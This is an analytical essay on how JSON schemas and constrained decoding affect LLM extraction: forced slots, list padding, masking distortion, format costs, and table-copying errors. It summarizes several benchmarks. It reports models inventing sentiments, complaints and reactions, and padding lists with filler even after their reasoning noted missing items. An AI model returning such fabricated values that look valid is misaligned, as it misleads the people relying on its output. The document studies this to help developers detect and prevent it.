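A developer writes a schema once, before the software has received any of the documents it will process. The schema for Sam's inbox requires at least one request per email. If Ana writes only to thank Sam for fixing the radiator, her email contains no requests, but the list must still have an entry. That entry is a forced slot, because nothing in the email can truthfully fill it. For a list with a minimum of k entries and a document with n true items:

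```
forced slots = max(0, k − n)
```

Single fields can be forced slots too. If Sam's `due_date` field didn't accept null, every request without a date would create one.

OpenAI's guide warns that models try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can cause hallucinations. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a specific sentence when the input doesn't fit. But the schema has to allow that answer. An empty list is invalid if the schema requires at least one item, and a sentence is invalid in an enum field unless it is one of the permitted values.

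Another approach is to give the model rules for filling gaps. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Apple's test of extraction from images, told models to use the schema's default value if it had one. Otherwise, models had to enter the first value of an enum, "#" for a string, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field, and 1 January 1970 for a date. A program can usually recognize "#" or the 1970 date as a placeholder, but 0, false and the first enum value look like real answers. In Sam's schema, a request of unknown category would become a "repair". Feng and colleagues used the same rules to prepare the gold answers, so the benchmark marks these placeholders as correct.

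In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) examined 9,542 public schemas and found that 7.7% require at least one entry in some list of strings or objects. Only 24 schemas require two or more. The common risk is therefore a list like Sam's, which requires at least one entry even though some documents have nothing to put in it.

### Thirteen models and an unanswerable question

*PhantomFill*, published in July 2026, tests forced slots on inputs that contain no answer at all. In the main experiment, the one about a post with no visible replies, the model sees the post and its numbers of likes and replies. The input and the question stay the same while the answer format changes:

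- In prose, the model writes two to four sentences and can simply report that there is no evidence.
- In the schema with escape values, enums include `insufficient_evidence`, and strings and lists can be null.
- In the schema without them, the model must choose a sentiment from an enum, fill a list to a minimum length, and supply a representative quote.

These are the shares of answers that described a reaction nobody could have seen:

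| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 nearly always declined to answer when responding in prose, and it used the escape values every time they were available, so it could clearly detect that the evidence was missing. Apart from one prose answer, it fabricated only when the schema had no escape value.

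The sentiment enum has no value for "unknown", so any output that meets the schema counts as a fabrication, which makes the 100% figures less surprising. The last column therefore measures how often a model followed the schema. The middle column is a better test of honesty because a model could give an honest answer there that also met the schema.

*PhantomFill* concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but most of the evidence for this comes from GPT-5.5. The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose answers on average, so the schema could raise that rate only slightly. The prose scores are also less certain than the others because a language model judged the answers. A second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

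The benchmark defines two rates, one for each schema:

```
Coerced Fabrication Rate = outputs with a concrete value in an unanswerable field
                           / all outputs            (no escape values)

Escape Utilization Rate  = 1 − outputs that fabricate / all outputs

(escape values in every field)
```

Together the two rates indicate whether adding escape values will help. GPT-5.5 scores 100% on both, so a developer can fix the problem by changing the schema. Sonnet scores 90% and 10%, so the same change would achieve little. Neither rate penalizes a model for breaking the format, so Haiku got a perfect 0% for coerced fabrication by refusing to fill in the form in all 40 trials.

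### Enums, strings and refusals

A second experiment used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema without escape values required the customer's mood (an enum), a list of complaints and a quote. GPT-5.5 reported a mood for all 20 tickets and invented complaints for three. It invented no quotes and wrote "no quote available" in the quote field.

A string field can hold a disclaimer like that, but an enum accepts only the values on its list. If the permitted moods are "satisfied", "neutral" and "frustrated", every valid answer is a claim about the customer. GPT-5.5 labeled customers "frustrated" on tickets marked as high priority with several earlier contacts. A human agent might guess the same, but the finished record would not show that it was a guess.

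A list of strings can contain a disclaimer such as "no complaints available", even when the list has a minimum length. *PhantomFill* groups such lists with enums, as fields that leave no room for a disclaimer, but its own results suggest otherwise, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints for only 3 of the 20 tickets.

When a schema allows no truthful value for a field, a model can answer truthfully only by breaking the schema. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON in all 40 trials with the social media posts, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A parser rejects such an explanation as it would a stray comma, so the developer sees a crash. *PhantomFill* calls this the "refusal tax". On the support tickets, Opus refused in a less disruptive way, by returning a JSON object of its own design with a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. The object still fails the schema, but a program can read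 the reason and send the ticket to a person. OpenAI's interface has a separate `refusal` field that software can check, but it is for requests the model declines on safety grounds.

When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field for all 20 tickets, so refusing didn't simply reflect caution about the form. Good behavior on one subject was also a poor predictor of behavior on another. Sonnet refused to invent anything about the customer on any ticket, but it invented public reactions in 90% of the trials with posts.

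An instruction in the prompt may not stop the fabrication. In a small test with ten trials per model, a line forbidding the model to infer sentiment had no effect on GPT-5.5 or three open models when the schema lacked escape values. Phi-4 went from 100% fabrication to none, but only by returning null in every field, which the schema doesn't allow.

Five open models also never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction in 40 trials each, although software enforced a schema that permitted it. They used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. *PhantomFill* interprets this as evidence that the models can produce the escape value but avoid it where it would replace an answer. However, all 12 uses came from two of the models, so there is no evidence that the other three would produce it in any field.

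### Three requests from an email with one

Most real documents contain some of what the schema asks for, and a model can fill the remaining required slots with other text from the document. Barali and Paudel give the example of an email that asks the recipient to estimate how much time they will spend on certain work. The prompt asked for all the requests, and the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence explaining that the accounting group knows the estimate is a guess, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

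Their study, from late 2026, covers 558 short documents, including emails, receipts, job ads, medical case reports and excerpts from meetings and novels. Each contains zero to six items of the kind requested. To produce the gold answers, an AI assistant revised existing human annotations under written rules, and one author then checked them. To test these answers, both authors counted the items in 40 documents without seeing them. One author's counts matched the gold answers in 35 documents and the other's in 38.

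Barali and Paudel asked eight open-weight models for one, three or five items. They preregistered their main comparisons and methods of analysis before the full run. A list counts as too long if it has more entries than the document has true items, ignoring placeholders and repeats. The table pools the results for requests of three or five items. The middle column covers documents with fewer items than requested, and the last covers every document with at least one item.

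| Condition | Lists that are too long | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
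| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing the models a minimum list length, k, raised the share of lists that were too long by about 20 percentage points. The models seem to have treated k as a target, since the share of lists with exactly k entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%. The share of true items left out barely changed, so the extra entries weren't true items that the models had previously missed.

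A third of the lists were already too long when no count was given, so Barali and Paudel also looked at only the documents that a model got exactly right without a count. With a minimum in the schema, 35.2% of those lists became too long, compared with 5.0% with a maximum. This suggests that most of the effect came from the minimum and not from changing the prompt or mentioning a number.

Another control used documents that already had enough items to meet the minimum. With the minimum imposed, the lists for these documents became slightly shorter, by 0.15 entries on average, while the lists for documents with too few items grew by 0.62 entries. The padding therefore depends on the minimum being higher than the number of items in the document.

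The 90.1% result with enforcement is largely due to the software, which makes it nearly impossible for the model to close the list before it has k entries. In most of the remaining cases, the model reached the minimum with placeholders or repeated entries, which the study doesn't count.

Adding "up to k" to the instruction made lists shorter on average but made more of them too long, which the average alone would hide. Suppose two emails each contain one request, and a model lists one request for the first and nine for the second. The average is five, and one list is too long. If adding "up to 3" changes both lists to three entries, the average falls to three, but both lists are too long.

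A minimum of one item, the usual value in public schemas, has a smaller effect unless software enforces it. On documents with no true items, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time when the schema gave no count, 42.3% when it set a minimum of one, and 82.4% when software enforced that minimum. A model using Sam's schema would therefore be likely to invent a request from Ana's thank-you note.

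These rates don't show how often padding happens in practice, because Barali and Paudel chose documents to cover each number of items equally. They also tested no closed models. Six more open-weight models on commercial hosting services also padded. The effect of model size is a separate question, because the smallest model often returned no readable list.

### What goes into the extra slots

Most of the extra entries were filler taken from the document, such as "Thanks, Alan". This filler made up 62.9% of the extra entries when the schema showed a minimum number of entries and 79.6% when the software enforced one. For a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to the list of items bought.

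When models were shown a minimum list length, another 29.5% of the extra entries were invented, and most of the rest were single items split in two. A matching program assigned these labels, and only 69% of the entries it labeled invented actually were. Correcting for its errors lowers the invented share to 23.4%. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, produced about 40% of all the extra entries, so the pooled shares partly reflect its output. Among the hosted models, only 5.6% of extra entries were invented.

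Models also add wrong items to lists that have no minimum length. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) audited extraction from 315 reports on cyberattacks. The models had to list the attackers, their techniques and the software vulnerabilities involved. They found most of the right answers but added many wrong ones. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the gold answers contained at most two.

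Qian had two language models label a sample of 360 entries and weighted the results to represent the full set:

| Type of entry | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| Background mention, such as a vulnerability from another attack | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack but not in the gold answer | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| No support in the report | 1.2% |
| Other | 3.3% |

Qian describes 65.6% as a share of the false positives, but the percentages add up to 100 only if the correct entries are included. Without them, background mentions make up about three-quarters of the errors. The second row is partly a problem with the gold answers, which list only the main entities in each attack. No person checked the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but so few entries were unsupported that invention was probably not the main problem.

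These findings show the limits of a source check, which searches the document for each entry. In Barali and Paudel's results, the check caught almost every invented entry, but it passed 46.6% of all extra entries when the model was shown a minimum list length. It also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, usually because the model had reworded them. Given lists with 100 correct entries and 100 extra ones, the check would keep roughly 81 of the correct entries and 47 of the extra ones, raising precision from 50% to 63%.

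A source check is even less useful when a document mentions something only to rule it out, because the check would accept any name that appears in the document. Qian inserted into reports a sentence that named a fake vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still listed the vulnerability in 26.7% of tests, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%.

A better check would test whether the entry is the right kind of thing, but that requires judgment. When Qian asked DeepSeek to check its own entries, it marked 93.3% of the correct ones as related to the attack, but also 92.5% of the false ones that appeared in the report. GLM marked 87.1% of the correct ones and 50.1% of those false ones as related, so its check was somewhat useful. A developer can find out whether a checker rejects false entries by testing it on entries already known to be wrong.

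Repeating the extraction can help people decide what to review first. Qian ran each extraction five times and ranked entries by how often they recurred. The top 30% were more accurate than the full set for every model and type of entry in the test data. For vulnerabilities, though, more than four in five entries in the top group were wrong; models repeat vulnerabilities mentioned only as background as readily as correct ones.

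Each list entry in Barali and Paudel's study was a single string. Padding could do more damage in a list of records. If a model adds the projector bulb to Sam's requests, it also has to supply a category and a due date. The task would come from the email, but the model could invent the date.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove the minimum from any list whose length depends on the document. This won't eliminate padding, since a third of lists were too long even without a required count. It also gives up the one advantage of an enforced minimum, which is that lists left out only 8.6% of true items. If a person reviews every record, keeping the minimum may be worthwhile, because it is easier to delete padding such as "Thanks, Alan" than to find a request that the model missed.

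For single fields, the equivalent is to allow null or add an "unknown" value to an enum. Developers also need to check whether the model uses these options correctly. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* gives credit for a correct null in a single field, but a correctly empty list adds nothing to the score because it contains no values to count. Such a benchmark can still penalize a model for padding a list that should be empty.

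If the minimum has to stay, a developer can add the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones," which Barali and Paudel tested. On average, this brought padding slightly below the level with no count, but the share of true items left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. The increase in omissions varied widely by model. With Gemma 4 31B, omissions rose only from 5.2% to 7.9%, while the share of lists that were too long fell from 62.5% to 16.0%. With Olmo 3.1 32B, omissions rose from 12.9% to 34.6%. Four of the hosted models still returned longer lists than they did with no count.

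Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced the share of lists that were too long from 90.1% to 51.0%, a much better result than *PhantomFill* found for escape values in open models. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because it told models to use "N/A" when information wasn't available. The tasks and models were also different. Here too, the option can cause omissions. With it, Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3% of its lists but left out 29.4% of the true items, compared with 9.9% without it.

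A maximum list length doesn't address forced slots, and it made no real difference to how many lists were too long. It also led models to leave out true items. When a document had more items than the maximum allowed, models left out 26% of the items that appeared first in the document and 48% of those that appeared fifth.

A low cap can still help when a model lists far too much and the true number is known to be small. Qian limited each list to three entries, which raised DeepSeek's precision on vulnerabilities from 0.060 to 0.381. This precision score pools entries from all reports, so a few reports with very long lists can dominate it. The F1 score averaged over reports rose only from 0.219 to 0.226. The cap removed many wrong entries without making the model much better at choosing the right ones.

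Describing the items more precisely worked better for some types of entry. When Qian changed the schema to ask for the main entities, the average F1 score for attacker groups rose from 0.679 to 0.789 for DeepSeek and from 0.637 to 0.803 for GLM. The scores for vulnerabilities barely changed.

Retrying with the validation error can repair broken JSON, but it is a bad response to a short list. The error tells the model that the list has too few entries, so a correct list of one request comes back to the model as a mistake. Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum:

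| Model | Too long before the retry | Too long after the retry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

Software that retries automatically should therefore treat a short list differently from a syntax error. It could accept the list or pass it to a person. Adding the "fewer is fine" line to the retry might also work, but Barali and Paudel didn't test it.

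Reasoning before answering didn't prevent padding either. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum length, the share of its lists that were too long rose from 43–47% without reasoning to 81–83% with it. Gemma 4 31B's share changed little, from 61.8% to 66.1%. A phrase search found that in 88–89% of Qwen's padded outputs, the reasoning mentioned the shortage of items before the model padded the list.

### The objection that the model is following instructions

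One could argue that a model that pads a list is doing what the developer asked. The schema is part of the request, and a minimum of three items is more specific than "list all the requests". A shorter list would also fail validation. On this view, the schema is at fault, and calling the output a hallucination or an error wrongly blames the model.

Barali and Paudel accept that the behavior is partly instruction-following, but argue that the request to list the true items should take priority because it concerns the document in hand, which the developer had not seen when writing the schema. A short list contains correct data, and a placeholder shows that something is missing, but a padded list is wrong and still passes the format checks. If meeting the minimum were all that mattered, any filler would be acceptable, including invented entries.

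They argue convincingly that the output is wrong. Sam needs a list of things people have asked for, and "Thanks, Alan" isn't a request, even if the schema requires another item. Their argument about who is at fault is less convincing, because most models returned shorter lists once the prompt allowed it, as one would expect if they had been following the minimum as an instruction.

But models could have met the minimum without padding the list. The entries were strings, so a list with one real request and two entries of "N/A" would have met a minimum of three without misleading anyone. Models could also have added a note outside the list when the software wasn't enforcing the schema. When models were shown a minimum, only 5.6% of outputs indicated in either way that items were missing. When the prompt explicitly offered "N/A" and the software enforced the minimum, 48.0% did.

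The objection is stronger for an enum with no value for "unknown". If the document doesn't give the answer, the developer's schema forces the model to either fill in a value the document doesn't support or return invalid output.

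## Forcing valid output during generation

A model can fail to follow a schema in its prompt, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it answered a form in prose. Constrained decoding prevents this. Developers often use it to fix the format, assuming that it doesn't change the content. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the constraint affects the choice of each token.

### Masking one token at a time

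The model runs as usual, and separate software decides which of its tokens to allow:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text the schema permits.
2. As the output grows, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar. After `"category": "` in Sam's schema, for example, the only possible continuations are `repair`, `purchase` and `other`.
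3. The model computes its token probabilities.
4. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, which is known as masking.
5. It renormalizes the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

Let m(v) be 1 if some valid record starts with the text so far followed by token v, and 0 if none does. Then:

```
masked P(v) = P(v) × m(v) / (sum of P(u) × m(u) over all tokens u)
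```

If the software always picks the most probable token, masking changes a record only when the model would otherwise have broken the grammar. In a record that would obey the grammar without masking, the most probable token at each step is already permitted, so the software still picks it.

One such case is a model that would have left a field blank. Suppose a schema has a field for the sentiment of a customer's message, and the message gives little away. If each value is a single token, the probabilities might look like this:

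| Value | Model's probability | After the schema forbids null |
|---|---|---|
| null | 70% | 0% |
| "positive" | 20% | 67% |
| "negative" | 10% | 33% |

The two permitted values keep their ratio of two to one, but the output doesn't show the model's uncertainty. The finished record contains "positive", just as it would if the customer had written only praise. The software could log how much probability it removed at each step to flag fields like this one, but the record itself has no place for that number.

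### Steered into the wrong label

Masking also distorts the probabilities of whole outputs, because it checks only that a valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a model is choosing a category label one letter at a time. Without a mask, it would write "order" 55% of the time, "purchase" 40% and "other" 5%. The schema doesn't allow "order". Of the two permitted labels, "purchase" is eight times as likely, so an ideal method would pick it 89% of the time.

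But the model gives the letter "o" a 60% probability, and the software allows it because "other" starts with "o". The software then blocks "r" as the next letter, leaving only "t". The lamps end up as "other" 60% of the time, or every time if the software always takes the most probable letter.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, name the quantity that masking leaves out. Expected future grammaticality, written c, is the probability that the model would reach a valid output if it continued freely from a given point. The correct rule for the next token uses c where masking uses m:

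```
correct P(v) = P(v) × c(text so far + v)
               / (sum of P(u) × c(text so far + u) over all tokens u)
```

For the lamps, c is 5/60 after "o" and 1 after "p". The weights are then 0.6 × 5/60 = 0.05 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which restores the ratio of one to eight. Masking in effect treats every c above zero as 1.

In their example, they asked a Mixtral model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000.

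Calculating c exactly would require considering every possible continuation. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by generating whole outputs and discarding the invalid ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the inefficiency of this method led people to constrained decoding. Rejection sampling would be impractical for long records when almost every attempt is invalid.

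Park and colleagues propose ASAp, a method that samples repeatedly. After each sample, it records how much probability led to invalid text and lowers the weight of those branches before the next. The estimates converge slowly on the correct probabilities, and the practical benefit was mixed. On one programming task, 1,588 of 2,000 ASAp samples solved the problem, compared with 12 for masking. On another, 69 ASAp samples did, compared with 363 for masking. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) found that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample on a full SQL grammar, while its own method, which learns the corrections in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds.

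These tests used code and similar formal languages. In a JSON record, most of the text is inside strings, where nearly any token is allowed, so this distortion probably matters mainly for enums. Correcting it also wouldn't restore the uncertainty lost in the sentiment field, because with null forbidden, "positive" has a probability of 67% under the correct rule too.

### ExtractBench with enforced schemas

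Providers offer different levels of enforcement. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, while its Structured Outputs feature also ensures that it follows the schema. Even the stronger guarantee doesn't prevent truncation, and it applies only to schemas the provider accepts.

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* shows how much that last condition can matter. After the prompt-only run, the researchers repeated all 210 attempts with each provider's enforcement switched on. Valid outputs fell from 107 (51%) to 77 (37%).

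Rejected schemas explain most of the fall. All three providers rejected the resume schema, so the number of valid resumes dropped from 26 in the first run to zero. Valid outputs for the other four document types fell only from 81 to 77, with none for the filings in either run. The two Claude models succeeded only on sports results. The timing of the tests may partly explain this. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) includes an update announcing support for more complex schemas, dated 4 February 2026, the month the benchmark came out.

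*ExtractBench* also reports that accuracy can decline when a provider accepts the schema. Its evidence is GPT-5's score on credit agreements, but the results for the other models give a different picture. These are the shares of fields each model got right, with invalid outputs counted as zero:

| Model | Credit agreements, prompt only | Credit agreements, enforced | Research papers, prompt only | Research papers, enforced |
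|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |

Enforcement helped all four Google and OpenAI models on research papers, which have some of the longest records, and raised their combined score from 15% to 37%. GPT-5 returned nothing for these papers in the first run, and enforcement seems to have fixed many of the empty responses. The improvement isn't visible in the paper's summary row, which lists the average for research papers as 14.7% with enforcement. The six models' individual figures average 24.5% with enforcement, up from 20.8% without it.

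*ExtractBench* suggests that GPT-5's drop on credit agreements may occur because keeping track of the grammar competes with the model's capacity to attend to the document. The benchmark doesn't test this conjecture, and it fits poorly with how masking works, since the software tracks the grammar and the model does the same computation as before. Two failed outputs could be a simpler explanation, since they would be enough to account for the 22 fields GPT-5 lost across ten agreements.

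### Wrong values in valid records

Enforcement also had little effect on accuracy in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (SOB), which tested it on 115 meeting transcripts. Both runs included the schema in the prompt, and the second also had the provider enforce it:

| Model | Valid outputs | Valid outputs, enforced | Value Accuracy | Value Accuracy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 0.237 | 0.270 |
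| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 0.180 | 0.173 |

Value Accuracy changed by between -0.007 and +0.033. Invalid outputs score zero, so these small changes mostly reflect how many outputs were valid. Dividing each score by the share of valid outputs gives the approximate accuracy of the valid ones, which changed by less than one percentage point for every model. Validity in the enforced runs was still well below 100%. SOB doesn't explain why, but its limit of 2,048 output tokens could have cut some records short.

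Enforcing a schema appears to reduce accuracy more in very small models, but part of the drop comes from how answers are counted. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with under 2 billion parameters a set of simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON. Correct answers that software could use fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

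In Ray's second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid whether the schema was only in the prompt or enforced during generation, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when it was enforced. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became an entry for 180 minutes. All 104 incorrect entries produced with the schema enforced had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error.

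Masking alone is an unlikely cause, because the outputs were already valid without it. If the software picked the most probable token each time, a mask that blocked only schema violations would have left every entry unchanged. The decoder may have imposed something stricter than the schema, such as a fixed order of fields or fixed spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Turning on enforcement can change the values even if the outputs were already valid, so developers need to check accuracy again afterward.

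### The cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax* tested models on math, science and logic questions to separate the effect of enforcing a format from the effect of requesting one. The models answered under three conditions: with no format requested, with a format requested in the prompt, and with that format also enforced. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The researchers found a statistically significant change in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the change appeared with the request alone. Better decoding methods, such as those that correct for masking, could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

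Models may lose accuracy because a requested format leads them to write out less of their reasoning. In 71% of cases, the formatted response was shorter than the free-form one. Correct answers became wrong most often when the length changed a lot in either direction, and least often when it stayed about the same.

Having the model work out its answer before formatting it recovered most of the loss. In one version, the model answered freely, then rewrote its answer in the required format in a second request. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. In the other version, the model reasoned at length before writing the formatted answer, which improved 43 and worsened 11.

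Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored about as well when the prompt asked for a format, and on average slightly better. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano's math score fell by 59 points, however, when OpenAI's software enforced XML, because the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, so the model's training in structured output may have covered only JSON.

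### Room to reason

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that these closed models seem unaffected only because the questions were too easy for them. On this view, a format doesn't hurt performance while a model has capacity to spare, but hurts it significantly as the task nears the model's limits. Fan tested four models on 100 hard competition math problems. The JSON schema required the models to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step. A control prompt asked for the same things in prose.

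| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Truncation caused most of Haiku's drop in accuracy. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its JSON responses, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so something else caused its loss. Fan's explanation that reasoning and formatting compete is plausible, but Fan couldn't check it without access to the internals of these closed models.

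Sonnet's immunity is also less certain than it appears from the table. When Fan later reran the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the experiment's original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. But Sonnet's scores with simpler schemas and with free reasoning stayed stable, so a real format effect could also explain the drop.

The evidence that forcing valid output reduces the accuracy of the strongest models is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. That is a difference of seven problems, which could be chance.

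Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's study but none in *The Format Tax*. The size of the schema probably explains most of the difference. *The Format Tax* used a schema that required little more than some reasoning and an answer. When Fan used a similarly small schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its score without any format.

A schema with no room for reasoning can be worse than a heavy one. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with a reasoning field and an answer field, but 17.0% with only an answer field. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to reply through a function call, a structured request to another program, cut its accuracy from 60% to 10%. Letting models reason first and format afterward recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

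It is unclear how far these results apply to extraction. Copying "9 March" from an email takes no reasoning, and *The Format Tax* notes that simple extraction may show smaller effects. Accuracy is more likely to suffer in fields that require a calculation or a judgment, such as the total value of a contract with several amendments. Answering freely first also adds a lot of output for long records, because the model has to write every value twice. Adding a short reasoning field only for the values that need one takes less output. Each reasoning field has to come before its value, because the model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet.

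### Keeping finished data away from the model

Sometimes the model receives values that are already structured. For example, an AI agent that searches for flights gets a table of results from another program and then writes it out again for the user. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Hoang, measures how many values an AI travel agent corrupted in doing this. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows.

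Across 50 queries, the model corrupted 11–13% of table cells, whether it wrote Markdown, JSON or JSON with an enforced schema. The formats differed only on the largest tables, where JSON with an enforced schema was the only one that did not deteriorate, although it took 1.5 times as long. In a fourth condition, the software sent the table straight to the user's screen, so no values changed.

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) then tested the effect of table size. The experiment used the first 5 to 100 rows of the same search results and asked for "only afternoon departures". A response counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every value matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct 83% of the time with 5 rows and 6% with 100. More capable models handled larger tables, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still correct in half its attempts at 198 rows. The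 model had to select rows as well as copy them, so the result doesn't show which step failed.

In related tests on tables of different sizes, Hoang examined 99 failures and found that in 96 of them, essentially every value was real but the set of rows was wrong. In one conversation, the model returned 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for the afternoon flights, it returned 45 rows of real flights, although only 11 qualified. An enforced schema would have accepted both responses despite the missing and extra rows.

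The company's deployed system avoids the problem by having the model translate a request such as "only afternoon departures" into a filter setting. An ordinary program then applies the filter and displays the rows. This method was correct in all 93 runs of the table-size experiment. In longer conversations it was correct 92.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% when the model rewrote the table, and most of its errors were wrong filter settings. Hoang works for the company that runs the system, but the advantage is easy to explain because the model can't alter the rows.

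Sam could use the same design once the repairs are in a database. For a request like "everything due this week", the model would only need to write a date filter. But a model would still have to write the values when extracting the repairs from Ana's email.

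## Do larger models add more than smaller ones?

Models of many sizes add unsupported entries to lists, but counting those entries is a poor way to rank the models. Suppose Sam runs two models on Ana's email about the radiator and the lamps. The larger model returns both requests and adds the projector bulb, which Ana didn't ask for. The smaller one returns a copy of the schema with no data in it. By this count the smaller model looks more faithful, although Sam can't use any of its output.

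### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares models from the same family and generation, because models from different companies differ in training as well as in size. The sizes also have to be known, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for their main commercial models. Comparing Claude Haiku with Claude Opus therefore compares product tiers rather than known sizes. Even a published count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have 80 billion parameters and do roughly the computation of a 3-billion-parameter model.

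The models should also get the same prompt, schema and output limit. The scorer has to count extra entries, omissions and unreadable outputs separately.

A researcher can measure how many extra entries a model returns, or how much that number rises when the schema calls for them. These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Qwen3.5 at four sizes

Barali and Paudel ran the closest thing to a fair test of model size. They gave models documents with fewer items than the schema's minimum. Four of the models were from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8, 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and all four received the same prompts with reasoning switched off. The main measure was the change in list length, which is the number of entries a model produced when the schema showed a minimum, minus the number it produced for the same document when the schema gave no count.

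| Model | Change in entries | 95% interval | Lists too long, no count | Lists too long, minimum shown | Unreadable, minimum shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.59 | −1.06 to −0.13 | 30.9% | 24.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +0.60 | −0.51 to +1.72 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.62 | +0.50 to +0.74 | 26.3% | 44.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.24 | +1.11 to +1.37 | 23.1% | 60.9% | 2.4% |

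The change in the number of entries rises with model size. The effect of raising the minimum from three to five also rises with size, and was −0.38, +0.12, +0.51 and +1.20 entries from the smallest model to the largest. This is the best evidence that larger models add more.

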